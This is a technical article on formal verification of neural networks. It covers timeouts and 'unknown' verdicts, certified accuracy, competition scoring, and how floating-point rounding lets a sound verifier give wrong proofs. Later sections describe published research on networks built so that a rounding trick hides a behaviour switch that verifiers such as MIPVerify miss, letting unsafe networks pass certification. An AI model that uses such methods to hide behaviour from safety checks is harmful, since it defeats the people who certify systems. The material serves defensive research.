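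Some "unknown" verdicts come from memory limits and numerical failures. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) allowed each run 20 GB of memory and, in most experiments, two hours. It also required a valid counterexample for every false property, so if a solver returned an input that didn't violate the property when checked, the problem counted as unsolved, even if the property was false.

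A user may also stop a run on purpose. Kaulen, König and Hoos trained a statistical model to predict, every 10 seconds, whether a run would finish within its 600-second limit. The model uses figures such as the current bounds, the number of unstable neurons, the depth of the splits and the share of parts already proven. If it predicts a timeout with more than 99% confidence, the program stops the run and records "unknown". The researchers tested this by simulation on recorded runs of three verifiers.

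On average, the method needed 36% of the original computing time. Among runs that lasted longer than 10 seconds, it identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The savings depended on the number of timeouts. On one set of 500 hard problems, the method cut α,β-CROWN's computing time from 51.7 hours to 2.5 hours and lost one of 193 answers. On a set of 980 easier problems with only one timeout, it saved 20% of the time and lost 10 answers.

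Stopping early can't cause a wrong proof, because it only adds "unknown" verdicts. But each of these verdicts depends on a prediction of what the tool would have done if it had kept running, and the prediction was wrong for those 10 problems.

### From ACAS Xu to certified image classifiers

In 2017 Reluplex left five of 171 checks on the ACAS Xu networks unresolved. Four were for the property that "clear of conflict" keeps a good score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The fifth was for a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Some of the successful runs were very long, including one of 50 hours.

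The 2026 competition included all five questions again among its 186 ACAS Xu problems and allowed 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that only α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Stony Brook University's Vibecheck settled them all. Faster hardware explains part of the progress, since all three ran on machines with a graphics processor, but nnenum also proved every true property without one.

Across the competition's main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. This total depends heavily on one benchmark of sentence classifiers, which supplies 1,080 of the problems and whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the problems on CIFAR-100 and 63% on classifiers trained for certification.

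Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, to select the mostly hard problems used for the last figure. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out.

| Images and size of allowed change (ε) | Timeouts, standard network | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
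| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The overall timeout rate was 5%, and the timeouts alone used almost 35 days of computing time. The rate for the worst network was 14.33%. Timeouts were least common for the networks trained for the largest changes, probably in part because those networks were less accurate. They misclassified more than 40% of the unaltered images, and no search is needed for an image that the network already gets wrong.

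### What a timeout depends on

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first row of the table and made no difference in the second. The timeout rate also depends on the exact property being checked. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check simplified versions of networks, allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In its main experiments, 1% of the queries on handwritten digits timed out. When the researchers varied how far the simplified network's output could differ from the original's, the average timeout rate rose to 3.6%. An aircraft taxiing network had the highest rate in the main experiments, at 5%, but it was also the only one run without a graphics processor, which may partly explain the difference.

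Complete verifiers differ in which problems they leave "unknown". Kaulen, König and Hoos ran three verifiers on the same 960 problems for a small digit classifier, using the same machine and a 600-second limit. α,β-CROWN settled 868, VeriNet 580 and Oval 430. All three use branch and bound, but α,β-CROWN settled at least 438 problems that Oval left "unknown".

A shorter time limit would also have produced "unknown" verdicts. In Kaulen's own runs, α,β-CROWN took between 100 and 1,000 seconds on 18 of the 60 problems he chose for the competition. With a limit of 100 seconds, it would have returned "unknown" on all 18.

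Even the order of the splits can change the verdict. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) compared two rules for choosing the next split on 34 ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of three hours each. The first rule found a counterexample in 30 runs and timed out in four, while the second found one in 32 and timed out in two. The property was therefore false in at least two of the runs where the first rule timed out. A timeout depends on the network, the property, the tool and the budget, and may disappear when any one of them changes. Comparing two timeout rates requires knowing the tool's settings, the hardware and the time limit behind each.

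## How unknown results and false alarms are counted

Researchers who measure the robustness of image classifiers usually count unknown results as failures, and competition organisers give them zero points. Engineers who use similar tools on flight software investigate every unknown result, because a single unresolved case leaves the proof incomplete.

Many of these cases go by the name "false alarm", which people use for three different situations:

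- A static analyser, a program that checks source code without running it, warns about an operation that can never fail.
- A verifier finds a violation that exists only in its relaxation, while the real network behaves correctly on that input. This is a *spurious counterexample*.
- A verifier fails to prove that a network is robust around an image, and the results list the image as "not certified" although no counterexample exists.

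Running the network once on a spurious counterexample is enough to show that it is spurious. Dismissing a warning about code takes further analysis, and an uncertified image may stay undecided no matter how long the verifier runs.

### Testing a counterexample on the real network

A relaxation often yields an input that seems to violate the property. For the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), the triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.75 at x = 0.5, which would violate the property f ≤ 0.6. But the real network outputs 0.5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The same input is a genuine counterexample to the property f ≤ 0.4, since 0.5 exceeds 0.4.

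A spurious counterexample also shows where the relaxation is too loose. At x = 0.5, the triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU an output of 0.75 when its real output is 0.5, while the second ReLU's value of 0 is exact. The verifier should therefore split on the first ReLU, and that split alone proves f ≤ 0.6. Researchers call this cycle of relaxing, testing and tightening counterexample-guided refinement.

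A failed test doesn't show that the property is true. CROWN with its default slope gives the bound f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is highest at x = 1, where the network outputs 0. So x = 1 is a spurious counterexample to f ≤ 0.4, but the property is false because x = 0.5 violates it.

The tools in the 2026 competition refine their relaxations in several ways. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples the region for counterexamples. It then tries a coarse relaxation, a tighter one and finally an exact analysis where possible. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still be unsafe.

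The organisers run each submitted counterexample on a fixed installation of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the property's constraints, so in principle they could accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly inside the region the property specifies. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but Ladner and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence against a tool that answered "verified".

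### False alarms in flight software

Astrée, a static analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, shows how far engineers can reduce false alarms. It tries to prove that a C program never has a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Because it is sound, it must warn about every operation it can't prove safe, so each warning is in effect an "unknown" verdict on one operation.

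Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* puts the typical rate for general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. A rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007, first presented in 2003) estimates that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years of manual proof.

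Blanchet and colleagues, who built Astrée, began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms to their causes and improved the analyser each time. One improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions.

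According to the École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software was free of run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes and produced no alarms. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports the same result for the A380's flight-control code after a 14-hour analysis.

In *Astrée*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe reducing alarms as users of the tool. Their first analysis of a control program with about 200,000 lines gave 467 alarms. Many came from one routine, where Astrée calculated ranges hundreds of times too wide. Astrée's developers added a setting that fixed this, leaving 327 alarms. The engineers then told Astrée to analyse an interpolation routine separately for each value of one variable, much as a verifier splits a region, and the count fell to 11. They eventually reached zero, but at least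 one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. The code checked two input values before dividing by their sum, but the inputs could apparently change between the check and the division.

Delmas and Souyris insist on investigating every alarm because one can hide another. After warning about an operation, Astrée analyses only the executions without the error, as if the program stopped whenever the error occurred. Suppose a program writes to position i of an array with four places, where i can be anything from 0 to 10, and then divides by x. Astrée warns about the write and continues as if i were at most 3. But a write outside the array might set x to zero, and Astrée would give no warning about the division.

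*INS*, a project description from the French national research agency (ANR), says that an analyser can avoid false alarms entirely if it specialises in one class of programs and properties, but that this is much harder for asynchronous software. An analyser can also be refined automatically from counterexamples, but Blanchet and colleagues note that this process may never finish.

An "unknown" from a neural network verifier is also harder to investigate by hand than an Astrée alarm, which points to a line of code whose variables usually stand for something an engineer understands. The "unknown" concerns the whole network, and most of the network's nodes have no such meaning.

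### Certified accuracy

The usual summary of a verifier's results on image classifiers is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. An undecided image counts as a failure, just like one with a known counterexample. The network's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have no counterexample. If the proofs are valid, robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy, and it can be much higher.

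The gap depends partly on the verifier. For the attack-trained digit classifier that Salman and colleagues tested, replacing the triangle relaxation with an exact solver raised the proven share from 38.4% to at least 65.6%.

If the verifier also reports its undecided cases, they give an upper limit:

proven share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ proven share + undecided share.

Konstantin Kaulen's six classifiers show what this range can change. The last column is calculated from the certified accuracies and timeouts that Ladner and colleagues list.

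| Images and ε | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 27.81–30.17% |
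| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 28.35–32.36% |

The upper limits are based on the assumption that every timeout occurred on a correctly classified image, which is plausible because a misclassified image needs no search. If some timeouts occurred on misclassified images, the upper limits would be lower.

In the first pair, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than the wider network's. But the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the standard network's images and 14.33% of the wider network's, so the data don't show which is more robust. The wider network could be anywhere from 12.34 points less robust to 8.57 points more robust.

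The answer depends on how many of the undecided images are robust. If that share, r, is the same for both networks, they tie when

66.04 + 6.58r = 60.28 + 14.33r,

which gives an r of about 0.74. If more than 74% of the undecided images are robust, the wider network is the more robust one. Nothing in the published figures indicates whether the share is above or below that, or whether it is the same for both networks.

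The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so certified accuracy can't determine the ranking there either. It still measures how much a user can rely on today, and the standard network has the higher certified accuracy in both CIFAR-10 pairs. But a developer can't infer from a lower certified accuracy that widening a network makes it less robust, because the wider network may only be harder to verify.

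### How competitions score an "unknown"

In the neural network competition, a tool gets 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property and loses 150 for an incorrect answer, so one incorrect answer cancels 15 correct ones. "Unknown", timeouts and errors all score 0. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

The penalty is meant to discourage guessing, but it works only if wrong guesses are detected. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A wrong "verified" therefore earns 10 points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

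Suppose a tool can't settle a property but answers "verified" anyway. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong and c the chance that a wrong answer is caught. The expected score is

10(1 − pc) − 150pc = 10 − 160pc.

This is better than the 0 points for "unknown" whenever pc is below 1/16, or 6.25%. If every wrong answer is caught, guessing "verified" raises the expected score only when the tool has less than a 6.25% chance of being wrong. If half are caught, the limit rises to 12.5%. If fewer than one in 16 are caught, answering "verified" raises the expected score even for a property that is certain to be false.

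SuperSimple would have lost points by guessing "verified" on ACAS Xu but could have gained points by doing so on CIFAR-100. It left 94 ACAS Xu properties undecided, of which 85 were true and 9 were false. Answering "verified" for all 94 would have earned 850 points and lost 1,350, because other tools had refuted all nine false ones. On CIFAR-100, it left 167 properties undecided. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 127 of these and couldn't decide the other 40. Answering "verified" for all 167 would have earned 1,670 points, unless another tool had a counterexample to one of the 40.

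SuperSimple didn't guess, and there is no sign that other teams tried to exploit the rule. But SobolBox, the sampling tool, received credit for 204 unsound "verified" verdicts, worth 2,040 points before scaling. It had only two incorrect results in total, for which it lost at most 300 points.

Some benchmarks already have known answers, including the networks built from logical formulas. The organisers plan to explore using these answers as the ground truth in future competitions, which would make wrong guesses easier to catch.

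SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify ordinary software. Its 2025 edition, described in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025), had more than 33,000 problems in C, each with an expected verdict.

| Answer | Neural network competition, 2026 | SV-COMP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | +10 | +2 |
| Correct violation | +10 | +1 |
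| Wrong proof | −150 | −32 |
| False alarm | −150 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

When the expected verdict is known and correct, a wrong proof is always caught. The expected score for guessing "verified" is then 2(1 − p) − 32p, where p is the chance of error, and it is positive only if p is below 1/17. This is almost the same threshold as in the neural network competition when c is 1. In many categories, SV-COMP also requires a *witness*, a file with evidence for the answer. A correct answer scores zero, the same as "unknown", unless a separate program confirms the witness.

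The two competitions also treat false alarms differently. In SV-COMP, a false alarm loses half as many points as a wrong proof. This fits their consequences, since a false alarm wastes an engineer's time while a wrong proof may let a fault into service. The neural network competition applies the same penalty to both. Agate, a new tool in 2026, proved 254 properties but finished with a score of 0. It had 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote the counterexamples.

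### What to report about each "unknown"

Scoring an "unknown" as 0 or counting its image as uncertified leaves out most of what a reader would want to know about it. Reporting four more details would make the result more useful.

- **Cause.** A timeout may disappear with more computing time, while an unsupported operation needs a different tool.
- **Budget.** This includes the time limit, the memory and the hardware.
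- **Tool version and settings.** Others need these to repeat the run, and a newer version may settle the property.
- **Best bound reached.** A bound that narrowly misses the threshold is a very different result from one that is far off.

Such an entry for the small network above and the property f ≤ 0.6 might read: "Unknown. CROWN, default slopes, no splitting. Bound inconclusive. Best upper bound 1.0, highest output found 0.5." A reader would learn that the true maximum lies between 0.5 and 1.0, and that the verifier stopped before trying better slopes or any splits.

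Papers on training robust classifiers often give only the standard and certified accuracy of each network. Without the number of undecided images, a reader can't calculate the upper limit on robust accuracy or tell a fragile network from one that is hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues publish more, including the time limits, the hardware, the exact code version of almost every tool and the result files. However, their summary tables give the numbers of solved problems and errors but not the reasons the remaining problems stayed open, and their figures for Kaulen's classifiers don't include the number of timeouts on correctly classified images.

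## How rounding and solver errors break a sound method

A verifier's soundness proof usually assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits and round the result of almost every operation, so a program can implement a sound method and still return "verified" for a false property. Running the network also involves rounding, so even a valid proof may describe a slightly different function from the deployed one.

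### A sum that depends on precision and order

Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions on a computer, have 24 significant binary digits in single precision and 53 in double precision. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can't store odd numbers. 2²⁴ + 1 is midway between the two nearest numbers that single precision can store, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. So (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Changing the order to (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 in both.

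Now let a node compute n(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic n(x) is just x. In single precision, with the additions in this order, it is 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Two properties then go wrong in opposite ways:

- **n(x) ≤ 0.5 for x from 0 to 1.** This is false in exact arithmetic, because n(1) = 1. A verifier that does these sums in single precision gets 0 at both ends of the range and returns "verified".
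- **n(x) ≥ 0.5 for x from 0.9 to 1.** This is true in exact arithmetic, and a verifier that never rounds proves it. A network running in single precision outputs 0 and violates it.

In the first case the verifier made an error, while in the second it correctly verified a network that differs from the one that runs.

### Errors inside the solver

The linear and mixed-integer solvers that many verifiers use also introduce errors, because they accept constraints that are violated by less than a small tolerance. In the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, the constraint s ≤ Mt forces s, the amount by which the output exceeds the input, to 0 when t is 0. If M is 10,000 and the solver accepts t = 0.000001 as 0, s can reach 0.01, and the solver may report a violation that the network can't produce.

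A tolerance can also cause a wrong proof. To prove a lower bound on h, a linear solver combines the constraints so that the variables cancel. If the solver ignores a leftover coefficient of −0.000001 on a variable that can reach 10,000, the valid bound may be 0.01 lower than the reported one. A reported bound of 0.005 could then correspond to a valid bound of −0.005, which does not prove that h is positive.

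A "verified" verdict can be wrong because the verifier rounded a bound in the unsafe direction, because the solver accepted a small constraint violation, or because the deployed network computes something different from the model that was verified. Better arithmetic in the verifier and solver can fix the first two problems but not the third.

### Inputs that contradict a complete verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for images that contradict the claims of MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the Gurobi solver, about ordinary trained networks. They trained two small convolutional networks to withstand adversarial attacks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then ran each network with five implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. All five compute the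 same function in exact arithmetic, but they round differently.

To create a borderline case, Jia and Rinard darkened a test image to the point where MIPVerify still found the network robust around it, but darkening it by another ten-millionth would change the verdict. They then used the verifier to find the altered image on which the correct class had the smallest lead, and made tiny random changes to that image. Rounding alone makes the computed scores fluctuate under such changes, and sometimes the fluctuation was enough to change the predicted class.

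The experiment tested five implementations on 32 images from each of two datasets, for 320 cases. The search found counterexamples in 82 cases, 16 on digits and 66 on CIFAR-10, with at least one for every implementation on each dataset. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Many of the remaining searches failed because the verifier timed out before it located the borderline closely enough. The experiment doesn't separate solver errors from differences in the deployed network, since either could explain a disagreement this close to the boundary.

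CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened borderline versions. Its bounds were too loose to certify images that close to the boundary, so it returned no wrong proofs in this test.

CROWN's loose bounds did not protect it from rounding errors when Jia and Rinard could design the network themselves. Verifiers commonly merge layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single linear layer, which saves time but changes the order of the arithmetic. Jia and Rinard built a network with a final ReLU whose largest possible input was zero, so in exact arithmetic the ReLU always output zero. CROWN concluded that the ReLU never became active and that the prediction could not change. In all five implementations, rounding could push the ReLU above zero and change the prediction. The scores differed by only about a ten-millionth, but another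 layer could have scaled them up to look normal.

### A network built to mislead the solver

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which a small rounding error can switch a whole behaviour on or off. Its central node adds a very large number, subtracts it again and then adds 1, which gives 1. A solver that does the sum in another order can lose the 1, just as single precision does in 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The solver then treats the node as always zero and leaves one of the network's two classes out of the analysis.

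In double precision, the large number has to exceed 2⁵³. Zombori and colleagues tried 17 values from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, each with 500 settings of another parameter, and used MIPVerify to check whether the prediction could change anywhere in the network's input range. It could, but MIPVerify reported that it could not for all 8,500 combinations with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK). Weights that large are easy to spot, so they also spread them over 20 or 50 layers. With this version, all three solvers produced wrong results in every test with a number above 2⁵⁴, and for more than 92% of the networks at 2⁵⁴.

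They then attached the switch to a digit classifier, so that slightly brightening one corner pixel made the classifier output the digit after the correct one. This change was small enough to fall inside the region being checked around every test image, so every image had a counterexample. MIPVerify should therefore have reported that 100% of the images were misclassified or vulnerable, but it reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original classifier.

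The deployed network and exact arithmetic agree in this case, so the fault lies entirely in the solver. Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against this particular design, which is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. The two large weights then no longer cancel, and the result no longer depends on a single rounding. In about half of the altered networks, this permanently disables the hidden behaviour. In the other half, the behaviour remains, but the verifier can detect it. MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images in one such network. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks would still work against this defence.

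### Rounding outwards

A verifier can avoid errors of its own by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2], which is wide but contains the exact answer, 1. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) names PyRAT as a verifier that uses rounded intervals. He lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

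Outward rounding widens the bounds a little, so a property that would be verified by a narrow margin can come back "unknown". Computing with exact fractions avoids the widening but takes far longer. Murray needed bounds on how much each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier can stretch its input. An earlier certifier had taken tens of hours to compute them in exact fractions. Murray computed them in 19.5 seconds by running the same method in double precision, tracking the rounding error and adding it to the result. The two sets of bounds differed by less than one part in ten billion.

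Mixed-integer solvers can also use directed rounding, or solve the problem in exact fractions. Jia and Rinard considered directed rounding more practical. An exact solver would also need an exact translation of the network into constraints, and its answer would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of provided. A second program that checks the solver's proof exactly can catch solver errors, but it still can't show that the deployed network matches the one in the proof.

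### Theoretical and deployed soundness

A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and *deployed soundness* if they hold for the program that actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in 2025 that theoretical soundness doesn't imply deployed soundness, even for verifiers that round outwards.

A correct bound on a node's exact output can exclude the value the network computes. One example is the node n(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ at x = 1. A verifier working in double precision makes no rounding error, so outward rounding leaves its interval at [1, 1], but a network running in single precision outputs 0. Using the same precision isn't enough. If the verifier works in single precision but subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ before adding x, it also gets [1, 1], and the network still outputs 0.

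Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depends on the computing environment, such as the precision or the order in which the machine adds numbers. The networks are harmless in exact arithmetic, but they can behave normally on one computer and not on another. The researchers write that these networks provably mislead every sound verifier they know of. Searching the exact function more thoroughly or bounding it more tightly wouldn't help, because it contains no violation.

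To cover the deployed network, a verifier has to know which operations the network performs and in what precision. The order of operations can be hard to determine. Zombori and colleagues point out that hardware may add numbers in parallel and group them differently from one run to the next, and that the number of possible groupings grows exponentially. For a plain weighted sum, a standard error bound covers every order. With n terms in single precision, the rounding error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers. For 784 terms, the number of pixels in a small digit image, the factor is about 0.00005. If the absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.005. If they add up to a million and the products mostly cancel, the error could be almost 50.

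This bound doesn't cover Winograd convolution, which replaces the plain sum with a different calculation. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to. Implementations can also differ in how they treat very small numbers. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces the smallest single-precision numbers with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. He worked out how to extend his error bounds to such libraries, and the extra error is tiny in single precision.

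### Fixed-point networks

Another remedy is to change the network so that its arithmetic is easy to predict. A fixed-point, or quantised, network stores its numbers as integers with a fixed scale. Integer additions have no rounding error, so their order doesn't matter as long as no sum exceeds the largest integer the hardware can hold. The network does round when it converts numbers to this format or rescales a result, but it does so at known points, which a verifier can include in the problem. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, does this with a mixed-integer program that reproduces the deployed network's behaviour bit by bit. A solver that works in floating point could still make errors when solving that program.

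Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for hardware that uses floating point. Suppose every activation and weight is a multiple of 0.01. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of 0.0001. If the hardware's error is always below 0.00005, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact result. For instance, a computed 0.12343 becomes 0.1234. The most extreme version is a binarised network, whose weights and activations take only two values, and sound and complete verifiers exist for such networks. The drawback is that developers have to train and deploy a coarser network. When Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

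### Modelling the rounding directly

A developer who wants to keep an ordinary floating-point network needs a verifier that accounts for the network's rounding. In 2022, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* found only a few papers that considered floating-point arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between theoretical soundness and practical implementation.

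Existing methods are limited mainly by network size. FMIPVerify adds bounds on the rounding error to a mixed-integer program, but its developers tested it on images of just 7 × 7 pixels. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* instead translates the network into a C program, including its floating-point operations, and analyses it with general software verifiers. The largest network in the paper's benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and according to Murray the software verifiers solve few of the problems.

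ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, handles larger networks by adding an allowance for rounding to each operation as it propagates bounds. In single precision, these allowances can add up until the bounds are too loose to be useful. When Murray ran ERAN's GPU version on five image classifiers, certified accuracy in single precision was 90% on one and almost zero on the other four.

### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

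Murray's own method begins with a different kind of bound, a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the margin between two classes can differ by at most L·d. A certifier can therefore call a network robust within a distance ε of an image if the margin at that image exceeds L·ε. For example, if the margin at the image is 0.5, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can't fall below 0.05 within that distance.

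This argument fails for a network that rounds, because its output can jump. In single precision, n(1) is 0, but for the next larger number that the format can store, about 1.00000012, n jumps to 2. No useful Lipschitz constant can describe such a jump. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin. His certifier requires

computed margin − L·ε − (error at the image + largest error in the region) > 0.

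The certifier subtracts two errors because the argument switches between the deployed network and the exact one twice. It starts with the margin that the deployed network computed for the original image and subtracts the error in it to get a margin for the exact network. It then uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact network's margin on any other image in the region. Finally, it subtracts the rounding error that the deployed network may make on that image. In the example above, total errors of 0.02 leave a margin of 0.03, so the image passes. If the errors total 0.08, the certifier issues no certificate.

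The certifier bounds the rounding error layer by layer. At each layer, it adds the new error to the error carried over from earlier layers, which the layer may have amplified. It also checks that no number grows too large for the format. Worst-case errors compound over many layers, so Murray adds an optional step before deployment, in which the certifier runs the network on the image in double precision and compares the result with the single-precision one. This comparison usually shows a much smaller error than the worst case.

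The table gives certified accuracy for both tools, first ignoring rounding in the network and then including single-precision rounding. Murray's figures include the extra double-precision step. For ERAN, he used a modified version that deliberately undercounts the rounding, so its single-precision results look better than they would under a fully sound analysis.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, single | ERAN, exact | ERAN, single |
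|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

Murray's certifier needed 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network. The comparison isn't neutral. All five networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which probably favours his method, while ERAN had the easier task of checking a smaller region around each image. But each tool's drop is measured against its own results, so it doesn't depend on which tool started higher. ERAN's drop was severe on three of the five networks.

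CIFAR-10 was also the hardest case for Murray's method. The rounding bound grows with the overall size of the input, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the allowed change ε was small. A character classifier with the same hidden layers lost very little. In half precision, which has 11 significant bits, neither tool certified any images. Murray's certifier also covers only fully connected ReLU networks. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind it, but not the Python program that produced these figures.

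### Ordinary and adversarial networks

Murray also measured how often rounding matters when nobody has tampered with the network. He tested three ordinary image classifiers with an earlier certifier that computes in exact fractions and has its own machine-checked proof, so any wrong certificate had to come from rounding in the deployed network.

A search that could choose any image found wrong certificates for all three networks. The distances ε were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter for image recognition. Murray then looked for errors that would matter to a user, namely certified test images with a counterexample at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. An attack that used only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found none.

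The result changed when Murray altered the networks so that one layer added a very large constant and the next cancelled it. The digit classifier's accuracy barely moved, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But the attack found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images, as well as 204 for the clothing classifier (2.5% of its certificates) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true number of wrong certificates could be higher. His new certifier rejected all of these images, but it also certified no others on the altered networks at those distances.

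The exact certifier treated the original and altered networks almost identically, because in exact arithmetic they are almost identical. How far one can trust a real-number proof therefore depends partly on where the network came from. A company that trained its own network by standard methods has little reason to expect million-fold cancellations, but an authority certifying an outside supplier's network can't assume there are none. Zombori and colleagues had the second case in mind when they warned that unsafe systems could pass certification.

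The size of the margin matters as much. Jia and Rinard had to adjust their images until the verifier could only just verify them before rounding could change a prediction, and the largest margin they overcame was 0.00032. Errors of that size would not threaten a proof that the margin h stays above 0.5, but they could invalidate a proof that h stays above 0.0000001. The verdict is "verified" in both cases, and even the reported bound may understate the true margin, because a verifier that uses branch and bound may stop as soon as its bound passes zero.

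A user can ask the verifier to prove h > δ instead of h > 0, where δ is a safety allowance. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing δ by intuition, or verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming the result only for ε = 0.09999, since neither provides a guarantee if the errors exceed the allowance. The allowance has to come from a calculated bound on the rounding error in both the verifier and the deployed network. For an ordinary network in single precision, that bound may be small compared with the margin, but calculating it requires knowing the precision and arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

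## Wrong "verified" verdicts found in competitions and tests

Programming mistakes, like rounding errors, can make a sound method produce a wrong proof, and they can be just as hard to notice. A wrong "verified" verdict looks the same as a correct one, and refuting it takes a real counterexample. But people mostly turn to a verifier after searches for counterexamples have failed.

Competitions face the same difficulty because they accept a "verified" verdict unless another tool produces a counterexample. This check is weakest on the hardest problems, where only one tool may give an answer.

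The α,β-CROWN team kept some problems with known counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound tools. It removed nearly all such problems from its vision transformer benchmark.

### The vision transformers of 2023 and 2026

A vision transformer is an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should give to every other. This calculation multiplies values that both depend on the input, which makes it harder to bound than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team proposed two small transformers for the 2023 competition. They classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% accuracy, and the task is to prove the networks robust for ε = 1/255. The team discarded every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or simple linear bounds gave a proof, then drew 100 of the rest for each network.

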